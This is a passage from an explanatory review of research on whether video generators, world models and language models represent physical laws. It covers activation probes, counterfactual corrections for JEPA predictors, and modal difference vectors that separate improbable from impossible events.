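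Probes on the autoencoder's latents scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the latents carry no physical signal and that the transformer constructs it. The claim about the transformer is well supported, but the claim about the latents is too strong. The latent is the transformer's only source of information about the test video, so whatever distinguishes possible from impossible videos must already be in it. The result shows that a linear probe cannot detect that distinction. As with Othello-GPT, an untrained network would be a useful comparison.

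The advantage over V-JEPA also needs qualification, because the comparison averages over blocks, including early ones where little is readable. The probes are trained on labelled examples and classify one video at a time, whereas V-JEPA scored 98% on pairs without labels, so that score is not comparable with the probes' 71.36%. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, the generators and the encoders all scored between about 55% and 68%, with neither group clearly ahead.

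### Does the signal depend on the path?

With 20 backward steps instead of 100, WAN's probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Running the model forwards from the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with a mild loss of quality. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost probe accuracy, and a more accurate method of taking the 20 steps restored part of it.

Esmati and colleagues take this as evidence that physical information depends on following the exact path between noise and video, which large steps fail to do. The partial recovery with a better method supports this interpretation, because that method followed the path more accurately in the same number of steps. However, they also cite Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), who found similar signals in a related generator after adding random noise directly to clean latents. Adding random noise also takes the model off the path, so some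 of the signal must survive away from it.

The fall in accuracy casts some doubt on the idea that the signal guides generation. If 20 steps are enough to produce a faithful video, and the probes can barely read the plausibility signal along those steps, the model may not need the signal for generation. This is only an inference, because the probes read the backward run, and the states of the forward run may differ.

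### Do the models know more than they show?

Esmati and colleagues suggest in their study's subtitle that video diffusion models may "know more than they show". To test whether WAN uses the information the probes read, they added noise to the activations of one block at a time while it generated a video. They then ran the new video backwards and scored it with the plausibility probe. If it scored as less plausible than the undisturbed version, they concluded that the block had influenced the video's physics.

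In WAN, noise had the most effect in blocks 0 to 8, far from the most readable block, block 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive near the beginning, and LTX near both ends. The researchers favour one possible explanation, that early blocks establish physical structure and later ones make it easier to read. But noise in an early block also passes through every later block, so it should do more damage to almost any property of the video, including its colours and textures. These results therefore leave it unclear whether the signal at block 22 affects the motion.

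The scoring makes the problem worse because the probe learned to separate possible from impossible benchmark videos, and nobody knows how it responds to distorted ones. A video of a blurred ball might get a low plausibility score even if the ball falls correctly. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's biases and that the interventions provide only partial causal evidence. Tracking the objects, as in the lamp and household experiments, would measure motion without relying on the probe.

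Recognising that a video is physically implausible doesn't always require representing a physical law. To recognise that an object has vanished behind a screen, a network needs to keep track of the object, but it doesn't need to represent momentum or the strength of gravity. The researchers also used Kang and colleagues' simulated videos to probe for the starting position and velocity of a ball following a parabola. The probes recovered position with an *R*² of at least 0.99, and velocity with an *R*² of 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two generators. However, both quantities are visible in the video, and they describe the ball's state rather than the law governing its motion.

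As with the decoded force in the orbit model, a better test would change the decoded velocity and check whether the generated ball travels further by the amount the parabola requires. A stronger test would change a decoded value for gravity and check whether every object in the scene falls differently.

The claim also compares models' activations with their output, which have been measured in separate studies. The probes classify benchmark videos, mostly about hidden objects, while the clearest evidence of physically wrong output comes from studies that used other scenes and often larger or newer generators. To show that a model's activations encode physics that its output violates, researchers would need to find an impossible event in that model's output and a correct expectation about the same event in its activations.

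The hanging-lamp experiment comes closer to supporting the claim, although it included no test of activations. Hunyuan's lamp followed the law when the model was given two seconds of motion, but stayed frozen when the model was given a single frame. Someone who tested only the single frame would have concluded that the model had not learned how a pendulum swings.

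## Simulators asked what would have happened under a different action

Most real events, unlike the swing of the hanging lamp, depend partly on something nobody recorded, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor. A model can predict such events perfectly and still have no basis for saying what would have happened under a different action.

### Two boxes that no experiment can tell apart

In a simple example, a sealed box has a lever and a lamp. Each time somebody uses it, a fair coin inside lands on 0 or 1. *U* is the coin's value, *X* is the lever's position, and *Y* is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. In box A, *Y* = *U*, so the lever does nothing. In box B, *Y* = *X* XOR *U*, which is 1 when exactly one of *X* and *U* is 1.

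| Coin *U* | Lever *X* | Box A: *Y* = *U* | Box B: *Y* = *X* XOR *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each lamp lights half the time, wherever the lever is set. A model trained on a million uses of box A therefore makes the same predictions as one trained on box B, and both are as accurate as possible. Choosing the lever's position at random doesn't help tell the boxes apart either.

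Suppose the lever was at 0 and the lamp stayed dark. In both boxes, the coin must have landed on 0. If the lever had been at 1, box A would have stayed dark and box B would have lit up. To tell the boxes apart, an experimenter would have to try both lever positions on the same toss, but the data contain only one position per toss.

This doesn't depend on the coin being fair. If it lands on 1 in 60% of flips, boxes A and B light at different rates, but a box with a separate, equally biased coin for each lever position would still be indistinguishable from box A.

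If the lever is a treatment and the lamp is recovery, the treatment in box A affects nobody, while in box B it cures half the patients and harms the other half. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for robots. Data on what happened after each action determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often a switch would have made things worse.

### The causal hierarchy

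The boxes are an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system by its hidden background variables, their probabilities, and a function that computes each observed variable from the background and the other variables. Such a description is enough to answer queries at three layers, which are, from lowest to highest, observation, intervention and counterfactual. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all such systems, in a technical sense, complete data from one layer are not enough to answer the queries at higher layers.

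Something therefore has to be added to the data, and in some cases it is available. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where scientists know the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute the counterfactual.

Randomised actions close only the lower of the two gaps between the three layers. Kim (2026) treats the gaps together in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, arguing that a model trained only to predict observed transitions can't identify counterfactual dynamics without further assumptions or interventions. Kim recommends, among other tests, substituting actions held out from training. This would catch a model that had merely learned which events tend to follow each other, but a model of box A would still pass the test on box B unless the tester could replay the same toss.

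The usual way to answer a counterfactual query, as in the barometer example, is to infer the hidden circumstances from what actually happened (a step called abduction), change the action, and predict again.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets out these steps for recorded drives. A direct prediction uses only the video up to the decision and the alternative action, while a counterfactual prediction also uses the video of what followed. Suppose a car braked and a cyclist ahead then swerved. If we ask what would have happened had the car changed lanes instead, the cyclist should still swerve, because the counterfactual keeps the other road users' movements as they were. A direct prediction could show the cyclist riding straight on.

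Abduction gives *U* = 0 for both boxes. Predicting the lamp at the other lever position also requires the rule that connects the coin to the lamp at that position. The data don't contain this rule, so it has to come from elsewhere.

### A boat in an unseen current

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines when physics can supply the missing rule. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which, like V-JEPA, predict an encoder's features instead of pixels. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers *z*, and a predictor *μ*(*z*, *a*) estimates the next list from the current one and the action *a*. The researchers left existing encoders unchanged and trained only the predictor, to minimise squared error, so it learns the average outcome of each action.

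The main example is a boat steered on a chosen heading while a hidden current pushes it. Before the boat moves, the best available prediction is the average over possible currents. Once it has moved, its position shows how far this particular current pushed it. But when an ordinary JEPA predicts where the boat would have ended up on another heading, it again averages over possible currents instead of using what the outcome revealed.

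The researchers prove that better training on factual transitions can't fix this. Their example is a continuous version of the boxes. The outcome under action *a* is a random number *U* between 0 and 1, and the outcome under *a*′ is *U* in one world and 1 − *U* in the other. If the observed outcome was 0.9, the counterfactual is 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, although every factual distribution is the same in both.

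The researchers show that reusing a generative model's random noise doesn't solve the problem either. The model produces each outcome from noise, so one could find the noise that yields the observed outcome and reuse it with the new action. But the noise can be relabelled separately for each action without changing any factual prediction. Box B, for example, is box A with the faces of the coin swapped whenever the lever is at 1. Generating two videos from the same noise therefore doesn't establish that they show the same gust of wind.

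### Adding back the surprise

The proposed correction takes the observed outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions:

*ẑ*(*a*′) = *z*_observed + *μ*(*z*, *a*′) − *μ*(*z*, *a*)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will end up at (0, 10) if it heads north and (10, 0) if it heads east, in metres east and north of its start. The boat heads north and ends up at (3, 8). With the correction, the model predicts that heading east would have taken it to (3, 8) + (10, 0) − (0, 10) = (13, −2). This keeps the current's push of 3 metres east and 2 south, and changes only the effect of the heading.

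This is exact if the current pushes equally hard everywhere. In general, it requires that the effect of changing the action be the same whatever the disturbance. The researchers derive an approximate version of this from the assumption that action and disturbance act as separate forces. If *s* is the state, *ε* the disturbance and *h* the duration of the transition, then

*s*_next = *s* + *h*·[*v*(*s*, *a*) + *b*(*s*, *ε*)] + *O*(*h*²)

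where *v* is the effect of the action, *b* the effect of the disturbance, and *O*(*h*²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as *h*². Subtracting the outcomes for the two actions gives *h*·[*v*(*s*, *a*′) − *v*(*s*, *a*)] + *O*(*h*²). The disturbance has dropped out of the main term. It can still matter through the remainder, because a boat on a different heading reaches different water, where the current may be different.

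With exact predictions, the correction's mean squared error is at most 4*C*²*h*⁴, where *C* measures the size of the remainder. The disturbance gives the outcomes a variance of order *h*² if different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The fraction left unexplained is therefore *O*(*h*²), so halving a sufficiently short transition cuts the bound on this fraction to about a quarter. The researchers also prove that no other method using the same information can guarantee a substantially smaller error. Their proof uses pairs of smooth worlds that satisfy the assumption and match on all factual data, so separate forces reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it.

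The predicted difference between the actions must also be causal. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, the recorded headings contain information about the current, and a model trained on them will fail to separate the effect of the steering from the effect of the current.

### Tests in simulators

A simulator can replay the same starting state and disturbance with another action, which gives the true counterfactual. The researchers used these replays only for scoring. Their four main environments were a robot hand, a robot arm, a ball-in-cup toy and a liquid-carrying task. Each had a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. The scores below are *R*² values, which measure the share of variance the predictions explain in physical quantities such as joint angles.

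| Method | *R*² across the four simulators |
|---|---|
| Copy the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Trained predictor alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Predictor with correction applied to the image features | 73–94% |
| Predictor with correction applied to decoded physical quantities | 86–96% |

The third row shows the best possible prediction without seeing the outcome. The corrected network beats it even though it models the dynamics less accurately. When the researchers swapped in the outcome from a different disturbance, the score fell to between −15% and 6%, so the gain comes from information about the particular event.

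The gain was this large partly because the researchers tuned the simulators so that the disturbance accounted for about half of the variance. A weaker disturbance would have left less to recover. Offsets also suit the method because they largely add to the effect of the command. An external load on the robot hand's palm was a better test of the method's range, and there the correction raised *R*² from about 40% to 87–89%. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the corrected model reached only 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much.

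The correction also helped in choosing actions. After seeing one outcome, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the corrected model, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. When there was a new disturbance at each step, reusing the earlier correction gave no consistent benefit.

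### When the correction makes things worse

A worn motor breaks the assumption because it scales the command instead of adding to it. Suppose motors deliver 90% of the command on average, and this one delivers 70%. Told to move 10 units forward, it moves 7 where the model predicted 9, an error of −2. For a command of 10 units backward, the model predicts −9 and the correction adds the same −2 to give −11, but the motor actually moves −7. The uncorrected prediction is off by 2 units and the corrected one by 4. In the robot hand with this kind of fault, the corrected model's *R*² fell to about −12%, which is worse than always guessing the mean, while the uncorrected predictor scored 41–42%.

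Contact causes a similar failure. In a block-pushing task, a small disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block, so the effect of changing the command depends heavily on the disturbance. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the correction scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocities, compared with 20–39% without the outcome.

The method can also fail because of the choice of coordinates. For the underwater vehicle, the correction was exact for the sine of the pitch angle but scored −38% for the cosine. A nose tilted up by 10° and one tilted down by 10° have the same cosine, but an upward push lowers the cosine in the first case and raises it in the second. The method also fails on raw pixels, because adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat.

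For the boat, the researchers tested how far the assumption holds by comparing the correction's squared error, using exact averages, with that of the best prediction that ignores the outcome. When the current's eddies were 1,000 boat lengths across, the correction's error was two millionths of the other error. The ratio rose to 0.08 at 5 boat lengths and 0.49 at 1.25, where alternative headings led the boat into noticeably different water. The speed at which the eddies drifted made little difference, because the boat meets them at the same moments on every heading. The correction therefore needs the current to be nearly the same across the places the boat might have gone, but the current can change over time.

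### What a counterfactual answer assumes

For the boxes, a trained model predicts 0.5 at both lever positions, so after *X* = 0 and *Y* = 0 the correction gives 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. That is right for box A but wrong for box B, where the squared error is four times that of answering 0.5. The user cannot tell from the data whether the corrected answer is wrong.

Factual data can expose some violations. For example, if outcomes are more spread out after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But an even spread doesn't show that the assumption holds, since both boxes produce an even spread. The researchers conclude that a user needs to know where the disturbance enters, have a simulator, or have a disturbance that lasts long enough to try both actions.

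A model's counterfactual answer thus depends on what it treats as staying the same, which we can learn by asking the counterfactual question but not from its predictions on factual data. After *X* = 0 and *Y* = 0, an answer of 0 for the other lever position means the model keeps the same coin toss and treats the lever as irrelevant. An answer of 1 means it keeps the toss and treats the lever as reversing it, while 0.5 suggests that it tosses the coin again. The test doesn't show whether the model's assumption is true of the box.

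For the corrected JEPA, the assumption that the surprise carries over to the other action comes from a line of arithmetic that the researchers added outside the network. The correction leaves the network's weights unchanged. The rise in *R*² is good evidence about the physics of these simulators and the predicted effects of actions, but it is not evidence that the predictor represents the current or can reason about alternatives to what happened.

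### Inferring more about the hidden circumstances

The *WhatIf* proposal is aimed at contact between objects, where a fixed correction fails. When a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, the model is meant to infer hidden properties such as mass and friction from the blocks' movements. It then builds a graph for each alternative action, showing which objects would affect which others. The graph for a grasp, for example, could leave out the collision. Like the JEPA correction, *WhatIf* adds a predicted difference to the observed outcome, but it calculates this difference for the inferred masses and friction instead of using the average.

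This could work better if the inferred properties are right. To encourage correct inferences without counterfactual data, Yang and colleagues propose a round-trip check. The model generates the counterfactual outcome, infers the hidden circumstances from it, and must recover the original outcome under the original action. The check can catch inconsistent reasoning, but both boxes pass it. In box B, a dark lamp at *X* = 0 implies *U* = 0, which gives a lit lamp at *X* = 1. That lit lamp again implies *U* = 0 and a dark lamp at *X* = 0. The model would have to choose between the boxes using the structure of the graph or simulated pairs of outcomes, which Yang and colleagues also allow for in training.

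They propose testing the model by cloning a simulator's state and running different actions with the same random seed, but they report no results. The JEPA correction has undergone this kind of test, but only in simulation and one transition at a time.

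## Language models and the line between improbable and impossible events

The simulators discussed so far learned from recorded motion. A language model learns from text, which describes dreams, jokes and dragons as well as real events, and nothing in the text reliably marks which of these could happen. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of short phrases to study the difference. The phrases in a set share a beginning and differ in their ending. In one set, somebody is chilling a drink:

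- Probable: using ice. This is possible and common.
- Improbable: using snow. This is possible but unusual.
- Impossible: using fire. This breaks a law of nature, though it could happen in a world with different laws.
- Inconceivable: using yesterday. This makes no literal sense in any world, because yesterday is not a physical thing.

These are modal categories, which sort events by whether they could happen.

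Improbable events break only contingent regularities, whereas impossible events break fixed ones. People rarely chill drinks with snow, but they could, and they probably would if freezers were rare. Nobody can chill a drink with fire, because fire heats it whatever people's habits are. A model that treats the habit as contingent and the physics as fixed should therefore classify chilling a drink with snow as improbable and chilling one with fire as impossible. Word counts are little help in separating the two, because both phrases are rare. The taxi models trained on efficient routes had a similar problem telling illegal turns from inefficient ones.

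The line between impossible and inconceivable depends more on words. Verbs place requirements on the nouns around them, which linguists call selectional restrictions. For example, "buy" requires a buyer that is alive, which rules out a laptop. A model could learn this from how people use the verb, without learning anything about what laptops can do.

### How people sort the phrases

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to label phrases as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense (the label for inconceivable phrases). Participants chose the intended label for 96% of the probable phrases, 55% of the improbable ones, 63% of the impossible ones and 83% of the inconceivable ones. Few of the mismatches crossed the line between improbable and impossible. People called improbable phrases probable 36% of the time and impossible only 7% of the time. They called impossible phrases nonsense 24% of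 the time and improbable 12% of the time. Some phrases are debatable. For example, washing your hair with a rainbow might break a physical law or the requirement that people wash with a liquid.

Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable. The last two were statistically indistinguishable, though the first group had mostly told those categories apart. People therefore seem to separate them by something other than likelihood. One proposal compares an inconceivable phrase to a type error in a computer program. A program asked for the square root of "dog" reports an error, not a very small number. Hu and colleagues find the proposal consistent with their results but don't claim to have shown it.

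### Sentence probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, so it also gives one for a whole sentence:

log P(sentence) = log P(*w*₁) + log P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + log P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + …

where *w*₁ is the first word, *w*₂ the second, and so on. The simplest test uses two sentences that differ in how ordinary the event is. The model passes if it gives the more ordinary one the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

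In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether five models, including BERT and GPT-2, assigned a higher probability to the more plausible sentence in a pair. When one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models were right 93–98% of the time. When both events were possible but one was less likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models were right 74–84% of the time, compared with 95% for people's average ratings.

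Kauf and colleagues describe this as a gap between the impossible and the unlikely. But a laptop buying a teacher violates a requirement of the verb (a selectional restriction), so it is inconceivable in the scheme above. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be relying on such restrictions, and ask for tests with impossible events that don't violate any, such as "After 10 coin tosses, she got 12 heads".

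The probabilities also depended heavily on the choice of words. The models' scores for the two versions of a pair correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence, while people's ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated. When the words were replaced with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"), the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.27 to 0.56 for the models and 0.90 for people.

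The phrases of Hu and colleagues come closer to the missing test, because most of their impossible events break a physical law and not a rule about a verb. For each phrase, they measured the surprisal of the ending:

*S* = −log P(ending | beginning)

averaged over the pieces into which the model divides the ending. Average surprisal increased from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable in all five neural networks they tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The differences remained after they allowed for how common each ending was. A program that only counts word sequences, using 2.6 trillion tokens of text, did not separate the four categories. The networks had evidently learned more than how often people write these exact phrases.

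These are differences between averages, however, so many individual pairs can still be in the wrong order. The probability of a sentence also differs from the probability of the event it describes. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is a very likely next word after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing". Unusual events are also overrepresented in text, because people seldom write about ordinary ones, such as ice chilling a drink.

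### When a related word misleads the model

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones when the topic of the sentence favours the wrong answer. One of its sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is typical. "Patient" and "guest" are possible but unusual, while "medication" and "stamp" can't discover anything. Of these four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. The paper calls "medication" and "stamp" impossible, but they belong with the laptop in the inconceivable category.

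The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, for 154 English pairs in each comparison. It labels each comparison with the corresponding endings from the example.

| Possible ending | Inanimate ending | Correct, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
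| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model did worse than guessing. No model scored above 50% on a similar comparison in Mandarin.

More training did not fix this. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. As the version with 1.4 billion parameters trained, its accuracy rose from 43% to 90% on comparisons like "doctor" and "medication" but fell from 46% to 25% on comparisons like "guest" and "medication". The model apparently learned that words on the same topic go together, which outweighed whatever it had learned about who can discover a cure. The largest model in the main comparison had 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for today's much larger systems.

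Sentence probability is therefore an unreliable guide to modal category. But a model can fail this test and still represent the category internally, because a sentence's probability also depends on its topic, grammar and word frequency. Kauf and colleagues had found early signs of such a representation. Linear probes could tell plausible from implausible sentences in the models' middle and late layers, although probes trained on cases like the laptop did worse on cases like the nanny.

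### Computing a modal difference vector

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the categories in the activations. For each two categories, they computed a modal difference vector, a direction in the activations that separates one from the other. For probable and impossible, the method works as follows:

1. Take a pair of sentences that differ only in the ending, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer".
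2. Run the model on each sentence and record the activations *h* at the final full stop, in one layer. By then, the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the impossible sentence's activations from the probable sentence's.
4. Repeat this for all the pairs and average the differences, which gives the vector *v*.
5. For a new pair, compute *h*·*v* for each sentence by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one.

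The researchers computed the vectors from Hu and colleagues' phrases. They chose the layer by cross-validation, computing the vectors on some of the pairs and checking them on the rest.

An invented example with two activations per sentence shows why this can work. Suppose the oven sentence gives (3, 1) and the freezer sentence gives (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). Chilling a drink with ice gives (4, 2) and with fire (2, 1), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is *v* = (2, 0). In a new pair, washing your hair with shampoo gives (5, 3) and with a rainbow (4, 6). Their dot products with *v* are 10 and 8, so the method correctly picks shampoo. The second activation differs more between these two sentences, but it has no effect because its changes in the earlier pairs were in opposite directions and cancelled out.

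A vector made this way is less able to memorise than a probe with a hidden layer. But the comparison is a forced choice, so it ranks one sentence above the other without showing whether the model treats either as impossible.

### Tests on other sentences

Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They used three sets of sentences that had played no part in computing the vectors:

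- Sentences by Goulding and colleagues (2024), in which some events are impossible for biological reasons ("Someone is about to be born with 2 wings"). The vectors came from violations of physics.
- The sentences with misleading topics that Michaelov and colleagues had used.
- The pairs of Kauf and colleagues, some of which contain the same words in a different order.

In the models with at least two billion parameters, the modal difference vectors did as well as sentence probability or better for every pair of categories in these sets. They reliably identified the possible event in the sentences with misleading topics, where probabilities were systematically wrong. A cruder method, which took the directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text and used the one that best sorted Hu and colleagues' phrases, also did well on those sentences. But it failed on the reordered sentences,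 and only the modal difference vectors worked on both sets.

This is good evidence that the models detect when an inanimate thing fills a role that needs a living one, even if their probabilities suggest otherwise. It is much weaker evidence about the line between improbable and impossible, because neither of the two misleading sets contains an event that breaks a law of nature. Only Goulding and colleagues' sentences test that line on new material, and those sentences aren't designed to mislead. A harder test would use pairs such as chilling wine with a marble bust, which is possible but off-topic, and chilling it with hot tea, which is on-topic but impossible.

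Results were mixed for the models with fewer than two billion parameters, and probability distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues describe a qualitative difference at around this size. However, four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, a much older family, so the difference could come from the training data rather than from size.

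### The last distinction to appear

The distinctions between categories emerged in the same order in three comparisons: from smaller to larger models, from early to late layers, and over the course of training one model, OLMo-2-7B. The first distinction was between inconceivable events and all others, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible. Hu and colleagues had already found that surprisal separates improbable from impossible events late in training. They compare this with studies of children, in which preschoolers can tell impossible events from ordinary ones but tend to call improbable events impossible too.

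Being neighbours on a scale does not alone explain why the improbable and the impossible are hard to separate, because the impossible and the inconceivable are also neighbours and they separate early. Ambiguous phrases are not a good explanation either, since people seldom confused improbable events with impossible ones.

A more likely explanation is that text gives less help with this distinction. Almost every sentence in the training data respects the requirements that verbs place on nouns, so a model gets constant practice with them. Snow and fire both complete the phrase about the drink grammatically and meaningfully, so telling them apart requires knowing a fact about heat.

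### Awake for hours, days and years

The categories are not always clear-cut, so Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the vectors could predict how many people would call an event possible. They described each sentence by its position along three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these three numbers what share of people gave each answer, and tested it on each sentence after training it on the others. For comparison, they trained another regression on sentence probability alone.

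The table gives some of Gemma-2-9B's results on the sentences from Goulding and colleagues. The second column shows the share of adults who called the event possible.

| Someone is about to … | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
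| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The predictions from sentence probability are nearly the same for five hours and five years. The predictions from the vectors put five hours, five days and five years in the same order as people's answers, though they still give five years a one-in-four chance of being possible. The researchers picked these examples, but across three datasets the vectors predicted people's answers better than all the alternatives, including some that also used three numbers per sentence.

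People have stayed awake for five days, but nearly half of the participants thought this was impossible, and the prediction of 0.67 reflects some of that doubt. The regression learned from people's answers to the other sentences, so it was predicting opinion rather than what is biologically possible. The figures show that the activations contain information that helps predict those opinions, but not that Gemma would sort the events this way without the regression.

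The table is also weak evidence about the improbable–impossible vector in particular. When Lepori and colleagues left out any one of the three vectors, the predictions for this dataset did not get significantly worse, so the other two may be enough to produce the pattern. Part of the pattern might also come from a cruder cue, the word "years". If that word pushes any sentence towards "impossible", the same method should give a low score to staying married for five years.

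### Does the sorting depend on the law?

To find out what each vector tracks, Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' positions along it with people's ratings of the same sentences. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated well with how likely people thought the event was. Positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated most strongly with how easy the event was to imagine. The improbable–impossible vector was the least clear, because positions along it correlated with ratings of likelihood, ease of imagining, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. None of the ratings asked whether an event broke a law of nature, so the comparison could not have detected a link with laws.

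In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also added a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings. For "Someone fixed the car with a", Gemma's normal completions included a hammer and a screwdriver. Pushing the activations towards "improbable" gave a rubber band, towards "impossible" a broken mirror, and towards "inconceivable" a smile.

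Other results fit these categories less well. Gemma's "impossible" tools for measuring furniture included a laser, which people do use, and Llama's "inconceivable" things to hit a ball with included a bat.

Lepori and colleagues scored the completions by their surprisal under the same model without the intervention. Surprisal generally increased in the expected order, from no intervention to the vectors that ran from "probable" to "improbable", "impossible" and "inconceivable". However, adding a strong vector in almost any direction might make a model's text more surprising, and they did not compare these vectors with random ones of the same strength. They also did not test the improbable–impossible vector in this experiment. The results are therefore some evidence that modal difference vectors affect what a model writes, but they do not show whether the model uses the improbable–impossible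 vector.

A vector could sort every sentence correctly without depending on the law that the impossible events break. For example, a network could sort the oven and freezer sentences by learning that people write about baking in ovens and freezing in freezers, and that they treat mixing the two up as absurd. It wouldn't need to represent heat or what heat does to batter.

Lepori and colleagues propose a more controlled test, in which researchers would write sentences that break physical principles in different ways and use the vectors to check whether a model represents each one as impossible. They cite McCoy and Ullman (2019), who asked people how much effort various magic spells would take. People thought it harder to conjure a frog out of nothing than to teleport one, which suggests that they treat some physical principles as more basic than others. The proposed test could show which principles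 a language model's categories reflect. For example, a model might class objects that pass through walls as impossible but not objects that appear from nowhere.

Such a test would need to pair each impossible sentence with an improbable one that is just as odd. Otherwise, the vector could succeed by detecting oddness. Describing the same event in different circumstances would also help. For example, a cup that hovers when someone lets go of it is impossible in a kitchen but normal aboard an orbiting space station. This differs from asking a model to follow stipulated rules, because the laws of physics are the same in both places.

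The coin tosses suggested by Kauf and colleagues allow an even cleaner version of this test. Getting 12 heads is impossible in 10 tosses but merely improbable in 15, with a chance of about 1.4%. If a model uses the rule that heads can't outnumber tosses, changing 10 to 15 should make it treat the sentence as improbable instead of impossible. The change should make little difference if the model relies on how odd the words sound together.

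## Language models asked to reason under changed rules

The coin-toss sentences change the circumstances but not the rule. Researchers can also change a rule, tell the model about the change, and check whether its answers follow the new rule. They usually call this a counterfactual task. "Counterfactual" has a looser meaning here than in the barometer example, because the model only has to work out what follows from the new rule, with no actual event to reason back from.

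Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function of two things: an input, and the conditions under which somebody performs the task. In "27 + 62", the two numbers are the input and the number base is a condition. Nearly all text uses base 10, so a model could get the sum right by remembering it, or by using a procedure that works only in base 10. To find out, the experimenter keeps the task and changes the base to 9:

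- Base 10: 7 + 2 = 9 and 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer is 89.
- Base 9: the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine. 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Converted to base 10, the two numbers are 2·9 + 7 = 25 and 6·9 + 2 = 56, which add up to 81, or 9². Addition works the same way in base 9 and base 10 except for the value at which a column carries, so a model with a general method for addition should do about equally well in each.

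### GPT-4 in 2023

A model might fail simply because it ignored the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one; after 28, the correct answer is 30.

The table gives results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step. All scores are percentages.

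| Task | Changed condition | Default score | Changed score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Placing objects from compass directions | Axes rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Working out a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
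| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The other four tasks were writing programs, drawing objects upside down or rotated, finding chords on retuned instruments, and identifying the subject and verb in sentences with a changed word order. GPT-4 also did worse on these under the changed conditions.

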